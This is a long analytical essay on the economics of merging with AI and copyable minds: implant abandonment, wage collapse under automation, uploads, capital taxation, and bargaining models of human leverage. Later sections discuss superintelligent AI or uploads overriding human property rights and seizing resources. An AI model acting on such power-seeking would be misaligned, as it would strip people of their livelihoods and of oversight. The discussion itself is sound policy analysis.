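Renting takes less money at the start than buying and avoids the risk of spending a fortune on equipment that soon becomes obsolete. But if most people rented from a few companies, the owners of those companies could collect most of the gains from merging. Darden School of Business reports that Korinek already regards firms such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they absorb growing amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves. Harari's "gods" might then be the people who owned the AI, while most merged humans worked hard to pay for theirs.

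Bublitz and colleagues think companies may have no right to own implants that have become part of someone. They worry about "app stores" for the brain and monthly subscriptions. They cite the legal principle, which emerged from the abolition of slavery, that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. This principle would be fairly easy to apply to an implant, but harder to apply to an AI in a data centre that formed part of a million people at once, since they couldn't each own it outright. Each might instead need a guaranteed legal right to go on using it.

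### When the company stops supporting its device

Some patients have already lost support for devices in their bodies. Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that restored limited vision to people with an inherited eye disease. European regulators approved it in 2011 and American regulators in 2013, according to Fierce Biotech, and Science Friday reports that more than 350 people received one. In 2019 the company began phasing it out and soon came close to financial collapse. By 2022, when Second Sight was planning to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants, patients could no longer get upgrades or repairs. One of them, Ross Doerr, said the company had promised him lifetime support.

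In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. Legal ownership of the implants in their eyes wouldn't have been enough to protect the Argus II patients. They also needed someone with the parts, software and knowledge to keep the implants working.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, lost her brain implant after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013. She had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three and rarely left the house, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. The device warned her of coming seizures, and she described it as a part of her that "could never be replaced". *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes its surgical removal as non-voluntary, while another account says she eventually agreed to it because nobody would be left to deal with a dead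 battery or a broken lead.

Zhao and Lin ask whether someone's consent before an operation should settle what happens to the implant years later. A patient can understand the surgical risks and still not know what depending on the device will be like. Zhao and Lin propose asking for consent again at regular intervals, and letting people leave a study without automatically agreeing to have the implant removed. The same reasoning applies to a contract to rent the artificial part. Someone who signed one before merging would be promising to give up something they had never experienced, and the AI might be doing most of their thinking by the time the company enforced the contract.

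Money often decides whether patients can keep their implants. *The ethics of explantation* quotes a finding that most sponsors of brain-implant trials don't pay for removal or for a rechargeable battery. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, insurers may refuse to cover a device's maintenance because it is still experimental, and manufacturers may stop making compatible hardware or software. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes a case in which participants were willing to take out second mortgages to keep their devices. If people will risk their homes for a device that treats one condition, a company could demand far more from someone whose job and memories depended on an implant.

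The physician and ethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a principle of "non-abandonment", under which researchers and sponsors would owe continuing care, and the money to pay for it, to people they had given implants. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* recommends that sponsors plan for spare parts, repairs and possible bankruptcy before a trial starts. A company selling mergers could set aside money in the same way, but it would have to support its customers for the rest of their lives, which could be centuries for uploads.

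A company can also harm its users by changing a service that keeps running. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working. Within days, the company brought back one of the older models, GPT-4o, for paying customers. Those users were separate from the model and could object to the change, but an update to a merged person's AI might also change whether that person objected.

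Uploads would be the most dependent, because stopping the computer they ran on would stop their whole mind. If the data survived, another company might be able to restart them, but only if it had compatible software and someone was willing to pay. People who planned to upload themselves would therefore need to arrange for a copy that other companies could run, and to do so before the scan, while they could still back out.

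## Wages, rents and population when minds can be copied

Owning the artificial part of a mind is worth less if everyone else can make more of the same thing. A company that can copy a working mind can add staff as fast as it can get computers, and each copy competes for work with both merged and unmerged people.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe such an economy with a short formula:

Y = F(K, H + M)

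Y is everything the economy produces in a year. K is capital, such as factories and tools, H is human labour, and M is machine labour, meaning work done by AI or robots. F is the rule that turns these inputs into output. The main assumption is that H and M can be added together, because one unit of machine labour can replace one unit of human labour. Employers therefore don't care which they use, so both earn the same wage, which in a competitive market equals the output that one more unit of labour would add.

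If machine labour (M) grows while capital (K) stays the same, the wage falls because each worker has fewer tools to work with. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that a newly added machine earns the going wage, while existing labour loses exactly as much as the owners of capital gain.

Over a longer period, people can build more factories. If K grows in proportion to H + M, each worker has as many tools as before and the wage recovers to its old level. The human share of total income still shrinks towards zero, because machines do nearly all the work. Capital might take decades to catch up, and wages could be low in the meantime. But wages could rise for a while if investors built the factories before the machines arrived.

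This recovery depends on being able to produce more of everything that labour needs, but nobody can produce more land or more of some minerals. As machine labour multiplies, it competes for these fixed resources, so wages fall and the owners of the resources collect the gains. Korinek's slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) present this as a return to an older pattern. Before the Industrial Revolution, the population could grow but land was scarce. In the industrial age, labour became the scarce input, which was good for workers, but AI would make labour easy to reproduce again.

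### An example with land

Suppose an economy uses only labour and land, T:

Y = T<sup>0.3</sup> (H + M)<sup>0.7</sup>

The economy has 100 units of land and 100 people, who each supply one unit of labour. Without machines, output is 100. The market divides it according to the exponents, with 70% going to labour and 30% to land, so the wage is 0.70 and total rent is 30.

Adding 900 units of machine labour raises the amount of labour tenfold, but output rises only about fivefold, to 501, because the amount of land is unchanged. Labour's 70% is now divided among 1,000 units instead of 100, so the wage falls to 0.35. Total rent rises to 150.

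Earnings also depend on who owns the machine labour. If ten people merge with AI and own all 900 units, each supplies 91 units of labour, including their own, and earns 91 times an unmerged worker's wage. If all 100 people own equal shares, each earns about 3.5 from labour, or five times the old wage.

| | No machines | Ten merged people own all 900 units | All 100 people own equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
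| Output | 100 | 501 | 501 |
| Wage per unit of labour | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total rent | 30 | 150 | 150 |
| Labour income of each owner of machines | – | 31.9 | 3.5 |
| Labour income of everyone else | 0.70 | 0.35 | – |

The wage per unit is the same in the last two columns. A merger changes who receives the 316 units of output that the machines earn, but doesn't stop the wage from falling. People could also receive that income without merging, for example by owning shares in a company that runs the machines.

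These figures leave out the cost of running the machines. People can profit by adding machines as long as each one earns more than it costs. Suppose each unit costs 0.07 to run. Owners would keep adding machines until the wage had fallen to 0.07, by which point the economy would have about 215,000 units of labour. Output would be 215 times its original level and total rent would be nearly 6,500, but a human worker would earn a tenth of the old wage. Each unit of machine labour would earn only what it cost, so in the long run a merged person without land would gain little from owning machines, while an unmerged landowner could be very rich.

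Better technology could keep wages up. In this example, doubling the productivity of the whole economy would cancel out a tenfold increase in labour, and the next tenfold increase would require another doubling. Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to concentrate on ways to use less land once land limits growth. If inventors succeeded quickly enough, wages might not fall at all.

Lower wages don't have to make people poorer either. In the example, human wages fall by 35 in total while rents rise by 120, so a 29% tax on the increase in rents could repay every worker's loss without reducing the amount of land. But without redistribution, workers who owned no land could become poorer even if their wages held steady, because they would have to compete for somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine rich landowners occupying the centres of cities while workers move to the edges and commute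 for longer.

### Wages after full automation

Automation has usually raised wages, even when workers received a smaller share of income. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages there and in eleven other industrialised countries. But their evidence comes from economies in which much work still required people.

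Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what could happen to wages as the work that only people can do runs out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) They divide jobs into small tasks that need different amounts of computing power to automate. Production needs all the tasks, so people who do the ones machines can't do are scarce and well paid. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new capital makes labour scarcer again, so wages depend on whether capital accumulates faster than automation spreads.

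| Simulated future | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
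| Machines take over tasks at a constant rate, but production needs a fixed resource | Peak after about 10 years; labour is no longer scarce after 25 |

In the last simulation, people always have some tasks to themselves, yet their wages still fall. The fixed resource reduces the return on new capital, so investment slows and eventually stops while automation continues. The resource has this effect even though it accounts for only 10% of total income. The timings depend on the numbers Korinek and Suh chose and aren't forecasts.

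In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse under full automation even without a fixed resource. They do not collapse in Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest case, because human and machine labour both still need a separate form of capital, and become more productive as people build more of it. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital can do every task, so a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital that could do the same job. The economy in their model still grows by 18% a year.

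People might prefer to leave some jobs to humans even after machines could do them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples and call such work "nostalgic jobs". If there are enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more optimistic about wages. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't. He expects AI to take over some part of all bottleneck work eventually, while people might keep some supplementary work to themselves. In both kinds of work, nobody will pay a person more than a computer would cost for the same job, so an accountant can't charge $40 an hour if the computing power to replace them costs $30.

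Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that labour and computing power were the only scarce resources. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, no such opportunity for improvement would remain, so total wages can't be lower. Some workers could still lose a lot when AI learned the last task that only they could do. Human wages would also become a tiny part of the economy. If each of the 8 billion human brains performed 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and computers eventually reached the long-run limit of 10<sup>54</sup> that Restrepo cites, people would supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of total computing power.

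People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, though, and the owners of AI could outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and in the example with land their total rises from 100 to 185. Landowners gain in that example, but a worker who owns no land loses half of their income.

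Restrepo also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, agrees that innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not indefinitely. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, fixed resources would again push wages down. In January 2025 Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

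Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if an AI is better at every job, it gains by concentrating on the jobs where its lead is greatest and leaving others to people. Barnett accepts this but points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how much those jobs will pay. A person might always be able to find work and still not earn enough to buy food. Barnett's wage forecast doesn't imply that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, charity or government payments instead.

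### Hanson's economy of uploads

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applies this reasoning to uploads, which he calls "ems". He assumes uploads are cheap to make, markets are competitive and regulation is light. An employer could train one upload as an engineer and copy it a million times, paying for the training only once. As long as an upload earned more than its computer cost to run, someone would have a reason to make another. Wages would therefore fall to near the cost of hardware, energy and cooling.

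Wages could fall close to the cost of running a copy without most people uploading. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 people had been scanned and engineers had found 1,000 useful small changes to make to the copies, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of that cost. He expects copies of the 1,000 most productive people, one in 8 million in a world of 8 billion, to earn most of the wages. He compares these people to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Scanning would destroy the brain at first, so companies would start with people at the peak of their careers and later choose younger people, who could learn more easily.

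Each successful person would give rise to a "clan" of copies that trusted one another more than family members do. A typical upload would think about 1,000 times faster than a human and work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Temporary copies would do most of the work, and each might finish a task in an hour and then retire or end. Longer-lived uploads would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience.

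These uploads would be poor in that they would earn little more than they cost to run, but they needn't feel hunger or illness, and they could spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Biological humans would earn no wages and would live like retirees on property and investments. Hanson expects their total wealth to grow quickly even as their share of the world's wealth falls.

For nearly everyone, uploading would be a poor way to stay employed. A person of ordinary ability could pay to upload and then have to compete with a million copies of the best worker in the same profession. Someone with enough savings might still upload to live longer or think faster, but would need income from something other than work.

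Hanson expected uploads to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human-level ability, but AI will probably reach that level before uploads arrive. Wages would still face the same pressure, because an AI is as easy to copy as an upload and doesn't require a brain scan. Uploads would be worse off, since they would have to compete with AI as well. At the chip rental prices given earlier, an upload running at five times human speed would cost about $8,000 for each hour it experienced. That cost would have to halve nearly eight times to compete with a person paid $40 an hour, and 13 times to compete with an AI that did the same work for $1.

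The economist Bryan Caplan accepts the central argument about wages. Writing for Econlib, he calls Malthus's theory of population "a colossal failure" for biological humans, but thinks it would apply if people could copy minds like software. He rejects much of the rest of the book in a longer Econlib critique (2016).

Caplan thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If so, Hanson's predictions about how uploads would live could be badly wrong, because they draw on how ordinary people behave. Hanson also expects uploads to be unusually hard-working and agreeable, so the two disagree mostly about how far this selection would go. Either way, the selection would tend to hold wages down, since an upload that asked for little would be cheaper to employ.

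Caplan also thinks Hanson underestimates how badly employers might treat uploads. Hanson argues that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain to motivate workers, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. Hanson also argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves, but this doesn't fully resolve the problem, because an owner who made only a small profit on each upload might be especially eager to get more work out of it. An upload would be safer if it could move to another company's computers.

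Hanson's economy doubles about every month. He bases this partly on how long factories take to produce their own weight in goods, and partly on how much growth sped up after farming and then industry arrived. Caplan objects that planning rules and shortages of natural resources would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Caplan is probably right that a month is too short. But slower growth would protect workers only if it limited the number of copies. If the economy ran short of natural resources while copying continued, wages would fall further.

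Caplan's last objection concerns property. Hanson hopes that uploads would leave human wealth alone because both groups would depend on the same laws and financial system. But uploads that think 1,000 times faster would pass through many generations in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a year would be around 40%. This assumes the risk stays the same however long the legal system has lasted, although one that had lasted for 99 generations might well survive the hundredth. Caplan doubts that uploads would rebel, because he expects employers to select them for docility.

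### When copies claim incomes and votes

Governments could respond to falling wages by paying everyone a basic income. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that this would be hard to sustain if digital minds had the same right to it as humans and could copy themselves freely.

Suppose a country has 100 million people and a fund that pays out $2 trillion a year, or $20,000 each. One million uploads then become citizens, and their number doubles every month. After seven months there are 128 million of them, enough to outvote the humans. After a year there are about 4.1 billion, and an equal share of the fund has fallen to less than $500. An upload on very cheap hardware might be able to live on that, but a human couldn't.

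Giving more to those in greater need might not help humans either. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If everyone's life counts equally and energy is scarce, there is a strong argument for giving the energy to the digital minds. They would also need less protection from disease, bad weather and old age. Some might be able to enjoy life far more intensely than any human can, which would strengthen their claim on some moral theories.

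Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude that humans should give everything up. They point out that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, no society would leave reproduction unregulated and promise to support every child. Governments could require people to set aside enough money to support a digital mind before creating it, or they could issue a limited number of permits. They could also make a person who created copies share a single vote with them. These rules needn't treat digital minds as inferior, because they would also be reasonable for humans who could copy themselves.

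Paying for copies in advance would also weaken the pressure for population growth. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, if new minds are supported from a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will come to dominate the population, which will grow until the resources run out. If each mind has to provide for its own copies, making more of them leaves less for each.

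Vote-sharing would work best for exact copies, which clearly have a common origin. But a merged person could also create thousands of new minds that weren't copies of anyone. If those minds deserved votes of their own, unmerged humans could still become a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might design new minds to support human rights and privileges, but they recognise that designing a mind to consent is ethically questionable. They also think both sides could benefit from a compromise. If digital minds made the economy vastly larger, humans could be extremely rich with only 0.01% of its resources.

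### The Malthusian race

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until most people can barely survive. For most of history this was roughly true. Korinek and Stiglitz write that richer countries have escaped this problem over the past two centuries because technology raised output faster than the population grew, and people chose to have fewer children. A population of machines could bring the problem back even if humans had no more children than they do now.

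Korinek and Stiglitz describe a race between unenhanced humans and AI entities, both of which need resources to survive and reproduce. AI keeps getting better at producing goods and cheaper to reproduce, while a child still takes 20 years and about as much food as ever to raise. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the amount of AI that a given sum can buy increases about a thousandfold in those 20 years.

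Competition between humans and AI might not be obvious at first, because AI would make many goods cheaper and would mainly need materials such as silicon, which few people want for themselves. People who owned useful patents or could program AI might do extremely well, while those without useful skills fell behind. As AI multiplied, it would use more land and energy, and the prices of both would rise faster than most people's incomes. The human population could fall even without starvation if many people decided that they couldn't afford children, or couldn't give them the space, education and prospects they wanted.

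In the past, when wages fell too low for people to feed themselves, the population shrank, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett points out that this wouldn't protect humans in an economy run by machines. If an AI could run on less energy than a person needs, it could keep working for wages on which a human would starve.

Korinek and Stiglitz think AI entities would take part in this race whatever their goals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But the race doesn't depend on AI wanting to expand. In the example with land, owners add machines because each one makes a profit, so the wage would fall even if the machines had no goals.

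### When merged humans become the competition

The same mechanism supports Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestion that "merge" and "stay separate" might differ only in the short run. The formula depends on the amount of machine labour, M, but not on who controls it. An unmerged worker in the example earns 0.35 whether the 900 units belong to ten merged people or to an AI acting for itself. The worker also faces the same demand for land if the merged people and the AI would use it in similar ways. So once merged humans are far enough ahead, unmerged humans are in the same position as they would be with separate AI.

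The claim would be false if the gap never became that wide. If everyone could merge on similar terms, few people would be left behind, and those who refused could still receive a share of the machine income. Each of the 100 people in the example would then have 3.5 from labour, despite the lower wage. Machine income could also be shared this way if AI stayed separate from humans.

Merged humans might also still care about everyone else. In the example, the ten merged people could restore the other 90 to their old wage by giving up about a tenth of their labour income. They might do so for parents, friends or fellow citizens, whereas an AI with unrelated goals would have no such reason. But those attachments could fade over generations, particularly if competition favoured merged people who shared nothing. A well-aligned separate AI might also be more generous than merged humans.

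Merged people might compete for jobs that separate AI could never get. If the public insisted on human judges, for example, a merged judge with a biological body and superhuman knowledge of the law might qualify. Unmerged people could then lose jobs that they would have kept, because of a nostalgic preference for humans, if AI had stayed separate. But they could keep those jobs if the public wanted unmerged judges, and they could benefit from merging if merged people did work that made ordinary workers more valuable.

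The claim also depends on how scarce fixed resources are. Korinek and Stiglitz note that AI might remove one limit after another, for example by collecting more of the sun's energy, of which humans use only a small fraction. If supplies stayed ahead of demand, neither merged humans nor separate AI would have to drive unmerged people into poverty. But a population that doubled every two years would use up a thousandfold increase in energy within 20 years. Expanding into space wouldn't keep up with steady doubling either, because a civilisation spreading at a constant speed could reach a volume that grew only with the cube of time. Supplies could therefore stay ahead only if population growth slowed.

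Ownership could make the biggest difference. Korinek and Stiglitz's comparison assumes that humans can't or don't own the separate AI. If they did, its earnings would go to them, perhaps including people who had never merged. Nobody could own merged humans in the same way, so merged humans would keep their earnings unless governments taxed them or persuaded them to share. Unmerged people could therefore be much better off living alongside AI that humans own than alongside merged humans. Korinek and Stiglitz think humans might keep control while AI was only somewhat more intelligent, since they could threaten to switch off its computers. But they compare a much larger gap in intelligence to the one between an adult and a two-year-old, who couldn't enforce a property right against the adult.

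## Property and bargaining power of humans who do not merge

If wages collapse, people who refuse to merge will need work that still pays or something else to live on. Economists have suggested that they could keep jobs that AI is too busy to do, live on investments, or hold land and energy that nobody is allowed to buy from them. Each option also requires that far more capable AIs and merged humans have a reason to leave people who have not merged alone.

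### Jobs when AI is better at everything

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He thinks most people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up to do a job.

In one of Smith's examples, an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the AI sees the patient, the economy gains $1,000 of medical care but gives up $2,000 of engineering. The human therefore gets the job, even though the AI would produce five times as much as a doctor, because the economy then gains $200 of medical care and keeps the engineering.

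A human doctor's pay depends on the price of computing power. A fifth of the AI's computing power would do as much medical work as the human. If the full amount costs $2,000, that fifth costs $400, and nobody would use it to replace a doctor who charges $200. But if more chips brought the full price down to $500, the same fifth would cost $100, and the doctor would have to charge $100 or less.

Smith replies that AI can stay expensive no matter how much of it exists, because a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for it. If average income reached $10 million, he thinks rich people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. That could happen, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it, as Barnett pointed out. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't determine the number of jobs either.

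Smith also makes an exception for energy, which people need to live, unlike computing power. If AI's owners could easily turn energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners found better uses for the city land under their stables. Smith thinks chip factories may limit AI before energy does, since the cost of building one doubles about every four years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he put the exception first. He wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy people need, and he called for some limit on data centres.

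The "nostalgic jobs" that customers prefer humans to do can support unmerged people only if those customers have money. Unmerged people could cut one another's hair, but to buy energy from outside their community they would have to sell something to merged people or to the owners of AI. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel add in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that human performers could keep some customers and still lose most of their share of spending if most people considered the machine version a reasonable substitute.

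### Living on capital

Hanson thought people could do without jobs. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared choosing what kinds of robots to create with choosing a country to retire to. Retirees look for low prices, people they like and protection from theft, and they care little about the locals' values. If highly capable robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human "retirement income" would buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

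*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that people would do much better with an AI that wanted them to be happy than with one that only traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's arrangement requires less of the AI, which has to respect property but doesn't have to like anyone.

The arrangement would do little for people without property. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population own about 1% of household-owned shares. Roughly half of their wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house is a poor investment for an automated economy because it doesn't help anyone produce chips, robots or energy. Farmland might do better, and the median American house costs about as much as 400 acres of pasture in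 Montana.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing unless redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. But if robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful without extra workers. Capital owners' share of income, historically 20% to 40%, could then approach 100%.

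After that, whoever saves more or invests better pulls further ahead every year. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. An unmerged family lives on its investments and spends 15% of its wealth annually, so its wealth grows by 5%. A much richer merged family spends 1%, so its wealth grows by 19%. After 20 years, the unmerged family has 2.7 times its original wealth and the merged family has 32 times.

The unmerged family can now buy far more of anything that factories produce, but perhaps not more land. If the price of land rises as fast as the merged family's wealth, the unmerged family can afford only a twelfth as much land as before. Hanson expects human retirees to grow richer while their share of the world's wealth falls. If they do, they could afford most things but might eventually be unable to pay for somewhere to live or grow food.

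Small investors may also miss the best investments. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working. Merged people might find it easier to avoid spending theirs if they had better financial advice, and those who never died would not have to divide their estates among heirs.

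A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay is more pessimistic, citing an argument by Beren. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know sooner than people which kinds to own. The human share of capital could then fall towards zero even without theft. Index funds partly protect small investors from this today by spreading their money across many companies, but they can't buy companies that never sell shares to the public.

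### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and top up small ones. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

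The tax would have to be global because investors can shift new investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor can leave the old factories where they are and build all the new ones in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as its rival after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, it will have twice as much within a year. A country that attracted most of the world's robots this way might become too powerful for the others to punish.

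Landowners can't move their land abroad, so governments could tax it without driving it away. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, much less than the 30% that went to landowners in the earlier example. A tax on resources would therefore raise little until they became scarcer.

If AI systems owned property, governments might tax them directly. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat setting this tax as a problem of optimal harvesting, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Taxing more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value future income compared with income today.

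Trammell and Patel claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht treats these as separate claims in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He found it hard to keep track of their argument, which also involves how quickly equipment wears out, who ultimately pays a tax and how countries cooperate. Zvi complains more generally in *Dos Capital* that people debating the economics of AI often leave their key assumptions unstated.

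Albrecht's distinction is useful because unmerged people could live well in an extremely unequal world. If the economy had grown a thousandfold, even a low tax that some capital escaped could support everyone, provided the payments kept up with the price of land and energy. But tax collectors would still have to be able to collect it from owners far more capable than they were.

### Land that nobody can sell to an AI

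Humans start out owning land and other fixed resources that AI will want. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a law against transferring these resources to AI, so that people could keep using them however high the price rose. They describe the result as a kind of human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

The law would have to limit sales because owners would be tempted to sell. People may be less patient than AI, and a superintelligence may be able to earn more from the same resource.

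Suppose a farm provides a woman with food and shelter worth $10,000 a year. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, the farm is worth $10,000 ÷ 0.05, or $200,000, to her. An AI that discounts at 2% would value the same income at $500,000. If it could also earn three times as much from the land, it would value the farm at $1.5 million. She might gladly sell for $600,000 and, if she invested the money well, never regret it. But if she spent it, her grandchildren would have no farm and couldn't afford to buy another. A more patient and productive merged buyer could make the same offer.

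Unlike land, energy is used up, so Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people permanent rights to use a certain amount every year. Alternatively, people could receive an equivalent income, regularly adjusted to keep pace with resource prices. In the earlier land example, a tenfold increase in labour raised the rent on one unit of land from 0.30 to 1.50. A fixed income of 0.30 would then cover only a fifth of a unit, while an adjusted income would rise to 1.50 and still cover a whole unit.

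| Protection | What people have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling land | Land they can use but can't transfer to AI | People who own no land get nothing |
| Permanent rights to energy | A fixed amount every year | Each person's portion shrinks if the population grows |
| Income tied to resource prices | Enough money to buy the same resources | Someone has to keep paying and measure prices honestly |

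Trammell and Patel mention a similar safeguard for capital, a limit on how fast people could spend their wealth. This might stop the poorest from using up assets that they and their descendants would need forever. Such rules are paternalistic because they stop adults from making deals that both sides want. The case for them is stronger where the seller's descendants would bear most of the loss and could never recover from it.

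Reserving land would reduce the rest of the economy's output only slightly at first. In the example, 1,000 units of labour produced 501 units of output with all the land. With nine-tenths of it, they would produce 486, or 3% less. On the remaining tenth, 100 people working by themselves could produce 50, half of what they had before AI. If AI's inventions doubled their productivity, they would be back to 100.

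The output lost to the reservation would grow with the economy, though. Once there were 215,000 units of labour, reserving a tenth of the land would still reduce output by 3%, but that would be about 670 units a year, nearly seven times the whole economy's output before AI. Whoever ran the machines would have a growing incentive to take the land back. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposals assume superintelligent AI wouldn't use its powers to override human property rights.

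### When humans have leverage

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out when that assumption could hold. The model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share *x*, and an AI, which gets the rest. Human welfare is:

welfare = 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>

Here *s* is how productive resources are in human hands, and *x* is the share of resources that humans hold. Before AI, humans hold all the resources and *s* = 1, so their welfare is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. Suppose AI's inventions raise *s* to 10. Humans then reach 0.63 when 10*x* = 1, so they need a share of 0.1 to live as well as they did before.

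If the AI doesn't care about humans, it will leave them that much only if it would otherwise lose more. Humans have two kinds of leverage. The AI may depend on things they supply, such as labour or chips, and they may be able to damage it if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures the AI's independence from 0 to 1, so an AI with an independence of 0.7 would lose 30% of its output without human cooperation. Humans can stay above their old level only if:

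share they need < (1 − AI's independence) + cost they can impose

The cost is also a fraction of the AI's output. With an independence of 0.7 and no ability to do damage, humans have leverage of 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 they need. With an independence of 0.95, they have only 0.05, which isn't enough. If they could also destroy 8% of the AI's output, their leverage would rise to 0.13, which would be enough. Once the AI is fully independent, they have to be able to destroy more than 10% of its output.

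A good deal is possible if this condition is met, but it isn't guaranteed. In a negotiation, each side can count only on what it would have if the talks failed. For humans this could be less than they had before AI, for example because the AI would outbid them for land. A strong enough bargainer would pay them just enough to keep them working.

This is also Mohseni's answer to Smith. Comparative advantage means that humans add something to what AI can do alone, but they have to add more than the share they need. They must also be hard to replace with one another. If several groups of people could supply the same thing, the AI could play them off against each other until each group got no more than it would have without a deal.

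Greater capability doesn't by itself reduce an AI's dependence on people. An AI that becomes twice as capable can do twice as much alone, but it also gains twice as much from human help. Dependence ends when AI and robots can do all the work, including making chips. People's threat to cause damage weakens even sooner if the amount they can destroy doesn't grow. If they can destroy 5 units of output, the loss would be serious for an AI that produces 10 units but minor for one that produces 10,000.

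Trammell and Patel put more faith in this second kind of leverage. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, so people might keep a say in politics after nobody needed their labour. The critical commenter on their essay replies that biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they would threaten a state less as it relied more on machines. If such threats did work, the state would have a reason to reduce the population that could make them. The reply is convincing, and unmerged people would be safer if their security didn't depend on threatening whoever ran the economy.

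### How much an AI would have to care

Once humans have no leverage, everything depends on alignment. Mohseni measures it by the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for an AI that cares about nothing else. Under any method of bargaining, a fully independent AI will leave humans as well off as before only if:

alignment ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + 0.63)

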